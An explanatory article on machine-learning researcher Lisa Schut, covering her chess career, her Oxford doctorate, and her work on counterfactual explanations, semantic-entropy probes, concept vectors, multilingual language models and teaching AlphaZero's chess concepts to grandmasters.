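# Lisa Schut: doctoral research at Oxford and interpretability work with Google DeepMind

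## Education, mentors and posts

Lisa Schut is a Dutch machine-learning researcher who has studied the knowledge in AI systems and how people might learn from it. She earned her doctorate at the University of Oxford, where she worked from 2020 to 2025 in OATML, Yarin Gal's Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group. Before that she played chess for the Netherlands. In her best-known study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program by Google's AI lab DeepMind that had learned the game by playing itself, and taught them to four grandmasters.

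AlphaZero, like today's chatbots, relies on a neural network, a very long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes these parameters until the outputs are good. The calculation runs in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are the network's internal representations. They must contain any information the network has computed about a chess position or a sentence, but the numbers have no labels. Interpretability is research that explains what such a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) estimates that a person doing one addition or multiplication per second would need hundreds of years to work through a single run of a model with seven billion parameters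 by hand, and a single run of a language model produces roughly one word.

### Chess and the first degrees

On *About*, a page of her personal site, Schut writes that she has had a passion for chess since she was eight, played her first World Youth Championship at twelve and by fourteen had become the youngest-ever member of the Dutch Olympic team. She played in the women's event of the Chess Olympiad, the world championship for national teams, in 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014, according to the Wikipedia article *Lisa Schut*. The article also lists her Woman International Master title in 2009, a silver medal among girls under eighteen at the 2012 World Youth Championship and the Dutch women's title in 2013. At the 2012 Olympiad in Istanbul she played third board for the Netherlands, behind Peng Zhaoqin and Tea Lanchava, according to OlimpBase's *40th Chess Olympiad (women)*. In 2014 she and her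 teammates founded ChessQueens, which supports female players in the Netherlands.

Her chess rating peaked at 2333 in September 2013. That is a strong rating, though well short of the 2500 that a grandmaster has to reach at some point. In the AlphaZero study, she could understand the positions AlphaZero produced far better than most people in her field, but she could not stand in for the experts the study set out to teach. By the time of the study, she had mostly stopped competing. After September 2015 she played only one more rated game, in March 2018.

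Schut took a BSc in econometrics and operations research at Erasmus University Rotterdam, then two master's degrees at Oxford, in statistics and in computer science. She gives no years for the master's degrees on her site, but in her thesis she calls the Department of Statistics "my first academic home at Oxford", so statistics probably came first. Her site's *Publications and Talks* page also lists one paper in more classical statistics, a 2019 conference contribution with Michel van de Velden and Alfonso Iodice D'Enza on how outliers affect cluster correspondence analysis, a technique for finding groups in categorical data.

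### Doctoral work in Gal's group

Schut joined OATML as a research assistant before she became a doctoral student there in 2020, according to an older copy of OATML's *Lisa Schut* page. Her supervisor, Gal, is known for methods of estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's answers, and her early papers also deal with uncertainty. In her acknowledgements, she writes that Gal "took a chance on me years ago" and credits him with teaching her how to do research, question ideas and become independent.

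Schut's doctorate was funded jointly by DeepMind and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the British public funder for those fields. The EPSRC money came through Oxford's training centre for Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, and the university's archive record for *How machine learning models encode knowledge* lists both the centre and the grant. DeepMind built AlphaZero, so it helped pay for research on its own system, and several of its researchers were Schut's co-authors. This is common in machine learning and is no reason to discount the results. DeepMind never released the trained network to the public, so its involvement helps explain how a doctoral student came to work on AlphaZero's internal representations.

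The current version of OATML's page *Lisa Schut* lists eleven papers from her years in the group. Schut is the first-named author of four, including two versions of an early project on counterfactual explanations, for which she shared first authorship with Oscar Key. These explanations show a user how an input would have to change for a model to decide differently. Gal co-wrote all of the papers except the two about AlphaZero, which suggests that the AlphaZero work grew out of her time at Google more than out of his group.

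She names four OATML colleagues as mentors: Lewis Smith, Clare Lyle, Sebastian Farquhar and Pascal Notin. The papers show what she worked on with three of them.

- Smith led a 2020 paper on capsule networks, a design for image models that tries to represent how the parts of an object fit together.
- Lyle led another 2020 paper, which linked how fast a model trains to how well it will handle new data. She then shared the lead with Robin Ru on a follow-up in 2021. Schut was a co-author on both.
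- Farquhar was the senior author, years later, of the study in which Schut and Gal asked whether multilingual language models work internally in English.

Schut and Key did the counterfactual project with Accenture Labs, the research arm of the consulting firm. In October 2020, Schut presented it at an Accenture symposium with the firm's Rory McGrath (a different person from Tom McGrath, who worked on AlphaZero). In 2021, she led a workshop paper with Edward Hu, Greg Yang and Gal on why a popular way of measuring uncertainty gets worse as networks grow wider.

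By then Schut was also supervising master's students. In *Publications and Talks* she names two whom she supervised or co-supervised, and both turned their projects into workshop papers in 2021. Benedikt Höltgen developed DeDUCE, an algorithm that produces counterfactual explanations for large image classifiers with little computation. It addressed the same problem as Schut's own first project, but at a larger scale. Höltgen wrote the paper with Schut, Jan Brauner and Gal. Albert Qiaochu Jiang studied with Lyle, Schut and Gal whether the "flatness" of a network explains the link between training speed and performance on new data. Schut last updated the list in January 2022, so it leaves out anyone she helped to supervise in the second half of her doctorate.

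### Internships at Google and a visit to Princeton

Schut interned at DeepMind, where Ulrich Paquet and his team hosted her, and then with Been Kim at Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group at the time. OATML gives no dates for either internship. The order comes from *About*, where Schut writes that she is at "Google Brain (now Google DeepMind)" and had previously interned at DeepMind. She must have written or edited that line after Google merged the two groups in April 2023.

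Of Schut's mentors, Kim has the influence on the thesis that is easiest to trace. Kim works on explanations in terms of concepts that people already use. In 2018 she and her colleagues introduced a method for finding a human concept, such as "striped", as a direction in a network's internal representations. Schut tests the assumptions behind that method in one chapter of the thesis. She also adapts Kim's diagram of what humans know and what machines know, and the AlphaZero study was a search for knowledge in the area that only the machine covers. In the acknowledgements, Schut tells Kim "You taught me so much about interpretability" and makes clear that the mentoring continued after the internship.

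Paquet, Nenad Tomašev and Tom McGrath brought experience with AlphaZero. In 2022 a team led by McGrath, which included Tomašev, Kim, Paquet and DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, published a search of AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that human players already have. Schut's study, with the same five people as co-authors, looks for concepts that players lack. Tomašev is listed second, and Paquet and Kim, her two hosts, are listed last, the usual place for those who oversaw the work. Tomašev and Schut also worked with eight others on a 2023 paper, led by DeepMind's Tom Zahavy, on training a league of AlphaZero players with different styles. McGrath later co-founded Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Schut thanks Tomašev and McGrath in a long list of collaborators without saying who did what.

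The first version of the AlphaZero study, a preprint by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), came out in October 2023, and she and Kim presented the work that month at a conference of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Five of her co-authors on the paper were from Google DeepMind, but nothing shows that Schut was on the company's staff. OATML says she interned at both groups, and two conference papers from 2025 still list Oxford as her affiliation.

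Those two papers came from a different collaboration. Schut visited the Computational Cognitive Science Lab at Princeton, where Tom Griffiths uses ideas from computer science to study human thinking, including how people should use limited time to think. Chess suits that question well because online platforms record millions of games and how long each player spent thinking. Schut led one of the two papers, *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (Schut, Russek and colleagues, 2025), which followed 1,873 players on the platform Lichess over months or years. The hypothesis came from artificial intelligence, where learning systems tend to do better when they mix real experience with experience simulated during planning, and when their training examples vary. Consistent with both ideas, players improved more if they thought longer before moving or met a wider range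 of openings. However, nobody assigned players to think longer, and keen players may both think longer and improve for other reasons, such as studying away from the board.

Schut was the third of seven authors on the companion paper, *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues picked two positions that come up often on Lichess and collected more than 12,000 moves from each. In one position, the obvious move is also the best. In the other, a deeper search by the chess engine Stockfish finds a different move that raises the estimated chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time on the clock thought longer, and the increase was much steeper in the second position, the only one where extra time led to better moves. Two positions are a small sample, as the authors note. The two papers show Schut's research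 turning towards how people learn, a question the AlphaZero study had raised when it tried to teach grandmasters something new.

### The thesis and what came after

Schut submitted her thesis for the DPhil, Oxford's PhD, as a member of Linacre College and dated it Trinity (summer) term 2025. Each of its four research chapters builds on a paper. She was first author of three: the early work on counterfactual explanations, the study of multilingual language models and the AlphaZero study. Angus Nicolson led the fourth, on the assumptions behind Kim's concept method, with Schut, Gal and the Oxford engineer Alison Noble as co-authors.

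In her thesis acknowledgements, Schut thanks two examiners, Max van Kleek and "Prof. Bau". Van Kleek studies how people interact with computers at Oxford. "Prof. Bau" is very likely David Bau of Northeastern University, a well-known interpretability researcher. If so, the examiners' fields match the thesis, which is partly about the internals of models and partly about the people who have to understand the explanations. The university's archive received the final text on 26 December 2025.

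Her public career record stops at about that point, and some websites are even further out of date. The University of Oxford's computer science department page, *Lisa Schut*, still lists her as a doctoral student, and her own site still places her at Google Brain, a group that no longer exists under that name. OATML's current page is the most reliable of the three for her status. It lists her as an alumna who completed her PhD in 2025 and gives no later employer. The lack of a listed employer is weak evidence about what she does now, since people who leave a university for a company often have no public staff page. She may well have a research post in 2026, but neither her former group nor her own site identifies one.

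## Computational experiments on uncertainty and internal representations

Schut's research at Oxford started with the uncertainty of a model's predictions and moved on to the internal representations behind them. She worked with Lyle and Ru on papers that gave a Bayesian argument for the link between training speed and performance, and used it to rank network designs without fully training each one, according to OATML. Her first project as a lead author used uncertainty to make a model's decisions easier for people to understand.

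### Counterfactual explanations

If a model predicts that a house is unlikely to sell for 300,000 dollars, a counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the house that the model would classify as likely to sell, such as the same house with better furnishings. This shows the owner what counted against the house and what to change. However, searching for such an example is almost the same calculation as searching for an adversarial example, a small change that fools a model but means nothing to a person. For instance, altering a few pixels can make a classifier read a 9 as a 4, even though a person would still see a 9.

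Schut, Key and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, wanted explanations that were realistic and unambiguous. Earlier methods usually needed a second model to judge realism. Schut and Key used the classifier's own uncertainty instead:

- **Epistemic uncertainty** comes from the model's lack of knowledge. It tends to be low for inputs that resemble the training data, so low epistemic uncertainty suggests a realistic example.
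- **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from ambiguity in the data itself, such as a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Low aleatoric uncertainty suggests a clear example.

To estimate both kinds of uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of separate networks (50 for images of digits) and averaged the predictions. An average of 50/50 between 4 and 9 can arise in two ways. Every network may assign the two digits equal probability because the image is ambiguous, or half may strongly favour 4 and half 9 because the networks have not learned enough about such images. The average for a digit gets close to 100% only when nearly all the networks assign it a high probability. A search that raises the average probability of the desired class therefore lowers both uncertainties. This is the "implicit minimisation" of the title, and it means the user doesn't have to tune a separate term for realism.

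The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the most useful single step each time:

1. Calculate how strongly a small change to each feature (a pixel, or an entry in a table) would affect the average prediction error for the desired class.
2. Change the most influential feature by a fixed amount.
3. Repeat until the average probability of the desired class reaches 99% or the steps run out. No feature may change more than five times.

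Users can also lock features that they cannot alter, such as a house's location.

Schut and Key tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on tables of breast-cancer measurements and Boston house prices. They measured realism with IM1, a score based on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. IM1 divides the rebuilding error of an autoencoder trained on the desired class by the error of one trained on the original class. Lower is better, and a score below 1 means the example looks more like the desired class than the original class. Schut and Key compared the method with a 2019 method by Van Looveren and Klaise and with the adversarial attack they had adapted for their own search. The table gives average IM1 scores, with the total size of the change in brackets.

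| Data | New method | Van Looveren and Klaise | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.98 (38.3) | 1.12 (47.7) | 1.11 (14.4) |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 (2.57) | 2.81 (1.27) | 1.06 (1.23) |
| Boston housing | 0.85 (1.47) | 2.55 (0.73) | 1.50 (0.72) |

The new method scored best for realism on all three datasets. But on the two tabular datasets, it made changes about twice as large as the other methods did, which is a drawback when the goal is a small change.

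The breast-cancer comparison is also less secure than it looks from the scores. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported a far better score for their own method than Schut and Key found. That score came from a smaller test set of 19 cases and was not significantly different from the new method's. Schut and Key ran the released code on both 100 and 19 cases and could not reproduce it, which they acknowledge in the paper. They did not ask doctors or other users to judge the explanations. IM1 measures whether an example resembles the right class, but a person might still learn little from an example that does.

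*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents a later method that keeps the basic idea but treats the two uncertainties separately. The search lowers epistemic uncertainty from the start, and aleatoric uncertainty once the desired class has a probability of at least 50%. Schut titled the thesis version of the 2021 work "Leveraging Uncertainty for Realistic Prototypes", which ties it to the example positions she used to teach chess concepts.

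### Detecting unreliable answers from a single response

A classifier spreads its uncertainty over a fixed list of classes. Language models have no such list: "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words with the same meaning, so uncertainty about the wording can look like uncertainty about the facts. In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy to separate the two. The procedure is to sample several answers to one question, typically ten, and use another language model to group the answers that imply each other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

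$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

If a model is asked "What is the capital of France?" ten times and every answer is a version of "Paris", there is one group and the entropy is 0. If five answers are Naples, three are Rome and two are Berlin, the entropy is $-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2)$, or about 1.03. Ten different cities would give about 2.30. A high value suggests that the model may be hallucinating, that is, making up a plausible answer. Entropy doesn't detect every wrong answer, because a model that gives the same wrong city ten times also scores 0.

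Because of the extra answers, semantic entropy requires five to ten times as much computation as a single response. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove this extra computation. Schut was the fourth of six authors. According to the paper, Jannik Kossen had the idea and wrote the paper, and Jiatong Han wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Schut helped to explore the idea at a hackathon, advised on interpretability and suggested extensive improvements to the text.

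The method uses a probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from another model's internal representations. For each training question, Han generated one ordinary answer and saved the internal representation at a chosen layer and word position. He then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe, a logistic regression, learned to predict this label from the saved representation. One to two thousand questions were enough for training, and nobody had to mark the answers right or wrong. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. It worked almost as well on the representation at the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer.

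The experiments covered five models, from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-3-70B, and four sets of factual questions. The team measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.7 and 0.95 at telling high semantic entropy from low. Some of the best scores may overstate this ability, because one medical dataset contains many yes-or-no questions. Their answers leave little room for different meanings, so a probe can do well there just by recognising the type of question.

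A further test provides stronger evidence that the probes track uncertainty. With each question, the team gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it was trained only on questions without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues tested how well the entropy probes catch wrong answers by comparing them with probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On familiar tasks the two performed about equally well, with average differences ranging from 2.0 AUROC points (hundredths) in favour of the accuracy probes to 2.8 in favour of the entropy probes. On tasks absent from training, the entropy probes did better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. This may be because accuracy probes can learn shortcuts that fail elsewhere, such as which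 subjects a model is bad at in one dataset. The lead on new tasks matters more, since users rarely ask questions like those in the training set.

The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers, so they suit cases where saving compute matters more than a few points of accuracy. The tests also used short answers, about 15 characters in one setting and 100 in the other, and models that are now several generations old. The results therefore give little evidence about errors in a long report or a long chain of reasoning.

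*SEReDeEP* (2025) builds the probes into a detector for retrieval-augmented models, which look up documents before answering. It reports that using a probe instead of full sampling loses about 10% of precision, but it takes that figure from earlier papers, so it is more a sign that other researchers have adopted the probes than a new test of them.

### What a concept vector captures

The probes worked because a simple linear model could detect uncertainty from a list of internal numbers. Much interpretability research relies on a broader assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, that models encode concepts as directions in their internal representations, called concept vectors. Kim's method, from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), finds one kind, the concept activation vector. To find one for "striped", a researcher runs photos of striped objects and a set of random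 photos through the network and records the internal representations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

Researchers use the vector to test whether a concept matters to a decision. For each image of a tiger, for example, they calculate whether a tiny push along the "striped" direction would raise the network's score for "tiger". The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. Random directions usually give about 0.5, so a score well above that suggests stripes count in favour of "tiger".

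In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested what these vectors represent. The study is also a chapter of Nicolson's thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), in which Nicolson thanks Schut for "really helping me push my work forwards".

Nobody knows for certain which concepts a network uses to classify ordinary photos, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. The team therefore built Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four shapes of varying colour and texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". A network that classifies nearly all the images correctly must be using the right concepts, and the team's network correctly classified 99.98% of images outside its training set.

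**Consistency across layers.** The team first asked whether a concept's vectors in two layers have the same effect. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the layers, $a$ the internal representation in the earlier layer, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two vectors. The effects match if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every input. Nicolson and his co-authors proved that this can hold only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with period $v_1$, which a real network is very unlikely to satisfy. In experiments, even a $v_2$ optimised to match left an error. The ordinary concept vectors did match better than random ones, so they have something in common across layers.

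The mismatch can change the explanation. In one Elements test, the "cross" concept appeared to count for a class in one layer and against it in the next. Across all the combinations of concept and class tested, the layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Substantial disagreement was more common, at 23% for Elements and 14% for ImageNet.

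Concept vectors can be entangled, meaning that a vector labelled "red" may also capture other concepts. The team trained networks on three versions of Elements. Colour and shape were unrelated in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and in the third every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" grew more alike with each version and were nearly the same in the third. In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is irrelevant to that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it was probably not relying on red, despite the high score.

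When the example images showed stripes only on the left, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". This can mislead a researcher who has not noticed the pattern, but the team could also compare left and right vectors to check whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears.

They then applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The TCAV scores looked plausible because irregular features of a mole counted towards a diagnosis of cancer, as a dermatologist would expect. But classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random. Using comparison images without the feature raised this to 60–75%, but then the vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to anything else. The team concluded that neither set of medical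 vectors could support an explanation, which a doctor could not have known from the scores alone.

These results are consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, since linear classifiers separated the shapes in Elements with over 93% accuracy in every layer that the team analysed. However, they undermine the stronger assumption that a vector represents only the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing several layers, checking which vectors resemble each other and plotting where in the image a vector is sensitive. They list the 2022 search for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, by several of Schut's other co-authors, among the papers that could have benefited from such checks. The warning also applies to Schut's own chess study, which represents concepts as vectors too.

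### The language inside multilingual models

Labels raise another problem in language models because the same concept has a different name in each language. A model might store one shared concept of "cat", a separate one for each language, or something close to the English word that it then translates. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested these possibilities in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, using four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B.

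The first tool was the logit lens, which the online author nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model turns the internal representation at its last layer into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers, which gives a rough view of the word the model is heading towards. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not first appear in English.

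To see how general the pattern was, Schut had each model generate 720 sentences. She used GPT-4o to judge whether an English translation or close synonym of each word had appeared in the earlier layers, and she and her co-authors checked 100 of these judgements by hand. In Mandarin, the share of words with an English match was 71% for Gemma, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama and 41% for Aya. Training data is a natural explanation for the differences, since Gemma was trained mainly on English and Aya on 23 languages. Schut, Gal and Farquhar also suggest that smaller models rely more on English, but size alone cannot explain the results, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and had a lower share. The test cannot show which language a model is using for words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch.

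The logit lens shows only that English words are present, and they might play no part in the output. For evidence of cause and effect, the team turned to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal representations to change its output:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

Here $h$ is the internal representation, $v$ the steering vector and $\gamma$ the steering strength. To steer a model towards love, for example, one can subtract the representation of "hate" from that of "love" and add the result. Schut and her co-authors built a dataset of 72 target words, with ten example sentences and ten prompts for each word in each of five languages. They then steered the models with two vectors, one for the topic and one for the output language. A trial succeeded if the new sentence contained the target word and was not nonsense.

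Topic vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. Schut and colleagues argue that concepts are therefore not fully shared, since vectors from every language should otherwise work equally well. This inference is reasonable, but English sentences may instead give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share, because the models were trained on far more English and split English words into fewer pieces (1.4 on average in Llama, against about 2 in French, German and Dutch). Vectors for the same topic were in fact very similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction.

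In the team's tests on capital cities, the models stored facts in similar layers whatever the language. When the researchers blended the English and Dutch representations of "the capital of Canada", the models still mostly gave the right city and tended to answer in English. Overall, the findings suggest that much of the models' knowledge is shared across languages, with a bias towards English that is strongest for nouns and verbs.

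The logit lens also showed vulgar words in the middle layers while Llama was writing harmless sentences. They were most frequent in Dutch, at 18%, compared with 6% in English and 8% in German. Llama's developers had trained it for safety in English, French and German but not in Dutch, so Schut and colleagues suggest that safety training may not carry over between languages. Their Mandarin result counts against this, since Llama was not safety-trained in Mandarin either, yet the rate there was only 7%.

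Other researchers have answered the title's question differently. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues used tasks with one-word answers and concluded that concepts are shared across languages but lie closer to English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar think the tasks may explain the difference, since open-ended writing leaves a model many possible next words. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) disagrees more sharply, concluding that models also rely on the input language for their internal processing. In its question-answering tests, GPT and Gemini models did better in the original language than in English translation for every language tested, and Llama and Mistral models did so in most. These accuracy results alone do not show which language the middle layers are closest to, because translating a question can remove details needed to answer it.

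## Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its internal representations contain many concepts a chess player would recognise. They calculated the values of more than a hundred familiar concepts, such as king safety or whether a side still has both bishops, for each position in 100,000 human games. They then trained probes to predict these values from each layer of the network, at many stages of its training. Many probes did poorly until about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, and then improved quickly.

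This method can only find concepts that someone has already defined. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers were choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't test for. The team also looked for recurring patterns without labels, and could not explain most of those in the later layers. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something new from AlphaZero.

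Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) took up that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In Kim's diagram, H is human knowledge and M is machine knowledge. Most interpretability research deals with the overlap, but they studied machine-unique knowledge (M−H), the part of M that lies outside H. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished both him and the commentators.

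The definition covers new combinations of familiar ideas as well as entirely new ideas, but not raw computing power, which a person cannot learn. A plan could therefore count as machine-unique even if a grandmaster recognised every idea in it.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of the final result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search then explores possible continuations. At each position $s$, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

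$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result estimated so far for the move, and $P$ is the probability the network gives it. $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, and $C$ controls how much the search explores. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. If a move has a probability of 0.5 and the search has tried it 49 times, its bonus is 0.1. A move with a probability of only 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 if the search has tried it 4 times. The search therefore starts with the moves the network rates as most probable but also checks less probable ones. In a real game, AlphaZero plays the move that the search tried most often.

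McGrath's team studied the network without the search. Schut and colleagues used the search as well, because they wanted concepts that explain a plan, and a plan takes several moves to unfold. The search tree also contains the weaker lines that AlphaZero explored but did not choose, which can be compared with the plan.

### Turning a plan into a vector

The method compares AlphaZero's chosen line with a weaker one. Let $z_t^+$ be the internal representation $t$ moves into the chosen line and $z_t^-$ the one at the same depth in the weaker line. If a concept motivates the plan, its vector $v$ should give the chosen line the higher score throughout:

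$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t\le T.$$

The L1 norm, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it tends to make most entries exactly zero, which fits the paper's definition of a concept as "a unit of knowledge", with irrelevant information removed. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, Schut and her co-authors reverse the inequality. They also add weaker lines that branch off later, which gives the vector more conditions to satisfy.

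A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Suppose that subtracting the weaker line from the chosen line gives (2, 1) at one depth and (2, −1) at the next, and that the chosen line must win by a margin of at least 1. A vector $(a, b)$ then has to satisfy

$$2a+b\ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 2a-b\ge 1.$$

Adding the two conditions gives $a \ge 0.5$, so the solution with the smallest L1 norm is (0.5, 0). The method keeps the first number, which is higher in the chosen line both times, and drops the second, which is higher once and lower once. The vector (0.6, 0.2) also meets both conditions, but its norm is 0.8 instead of 0.5.

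The margin of 1 is illustrative. The published constraint has no margin, so a vector of zeros would satisfy it with the smallest possible norm. The team's software presumably used another condition to rule out that solution.

In the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that humans had already labelled. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into its two outputs, the constraints held on new examples 99% of the time for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. AlphaZero also solved more puzzles on a strategic theme when the team pushed its internal representations towards the vector for that theme, which is evidence that the vectors affect its moves.

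Finding new concepts was harder. Schut explains in her thesis that the team looked for a concept in each position separately. Layer 19 has 16,384 numbers, so with the few conditions a single position provides, a vector can separate two lines of play by chance. The method therefore depends heavily on the filters that come next.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The team generated 1,308 games in which AlphaZero played itself from a range of openings. They kept 3,974 positions where the final version and a slightly weaker one, rated 75 points lower, chose different moves. AlphaZero had probably learned the right move in these positions late in training, when it was already very strong.

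The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, the team collected prototypes, positions where the same vector also separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a weaker one. The student was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. The team trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

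Students improved much more on a concept's prototypes after training on other prototypes of that concept than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But the prototypes also improved the students' play in random positions more than random training positions did, so some of the benefit was general. The filter may favour positions that are good teaching material for many reasons, as well as those that share a single idea.

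The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions produced 8,269 independent directions and the human positions 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The counts for the raw inputs were nearly equal (728 and 730), so greater variety in AlphaZero's board positions does not seem to explain the difference.

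For each concept vector, the team then measured how well they could rebuild it from the main directions in each set of games. If $u_i^h$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^a$ those from AlphaZero's games, the novelty score is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2.$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose human games vary only in the first number and AlphaZero's games vary in both. Both sets of directions can rebuild (0.5, 0) perfectly, so it scores 0 and fails. AlphaZero's directions can also rebuild (0, 0.5) perfectly, but the human directions cannot rebuild it at all, which leaves an error of 0.25, so that vector scores 0.25 and passes. In the study, the team required a concept to score above zero for every number of directions $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts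 that had passed the first filter.

The score measures what appears in a sample of human games, not everything humans know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, and that describing a new concept in words will make it sound like an old one.

### The test with four grandmasters

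The preprint's acknowledgements name the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was world champion from 2000 to 2007, Hou is a former women's world champion, and Gukesh won the world title in 2024, between the two versions of the study. The results are anonymous, so nobody outside the team can match a score to a player. Kramnik had previously co-authored McGrath's study and assessed AlphaZero's games for it.

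Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They solved the puzzles at home and never saw a label or description of a concept.

1. In Phase 1, they had two hours to choose moves and write down their thoughts.
2. In Phase 2, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations.
3. In Phase 3, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts.

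The team divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3 at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes showed faulty reasoning. The article gives a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the Phase 1 puzzles again in Phase 2. Three of the players saw 24 different puzzles, and the fourth saw 31.

| Grandmaster | Before learning | After learning | Change in percentage points |
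|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). For the fourth player, the article gives a rise of 6 points, which does not fit its count of 7 out of 15. The preprint gives a rise from 38% to 44%, and 44% would fit 7 out of 16.

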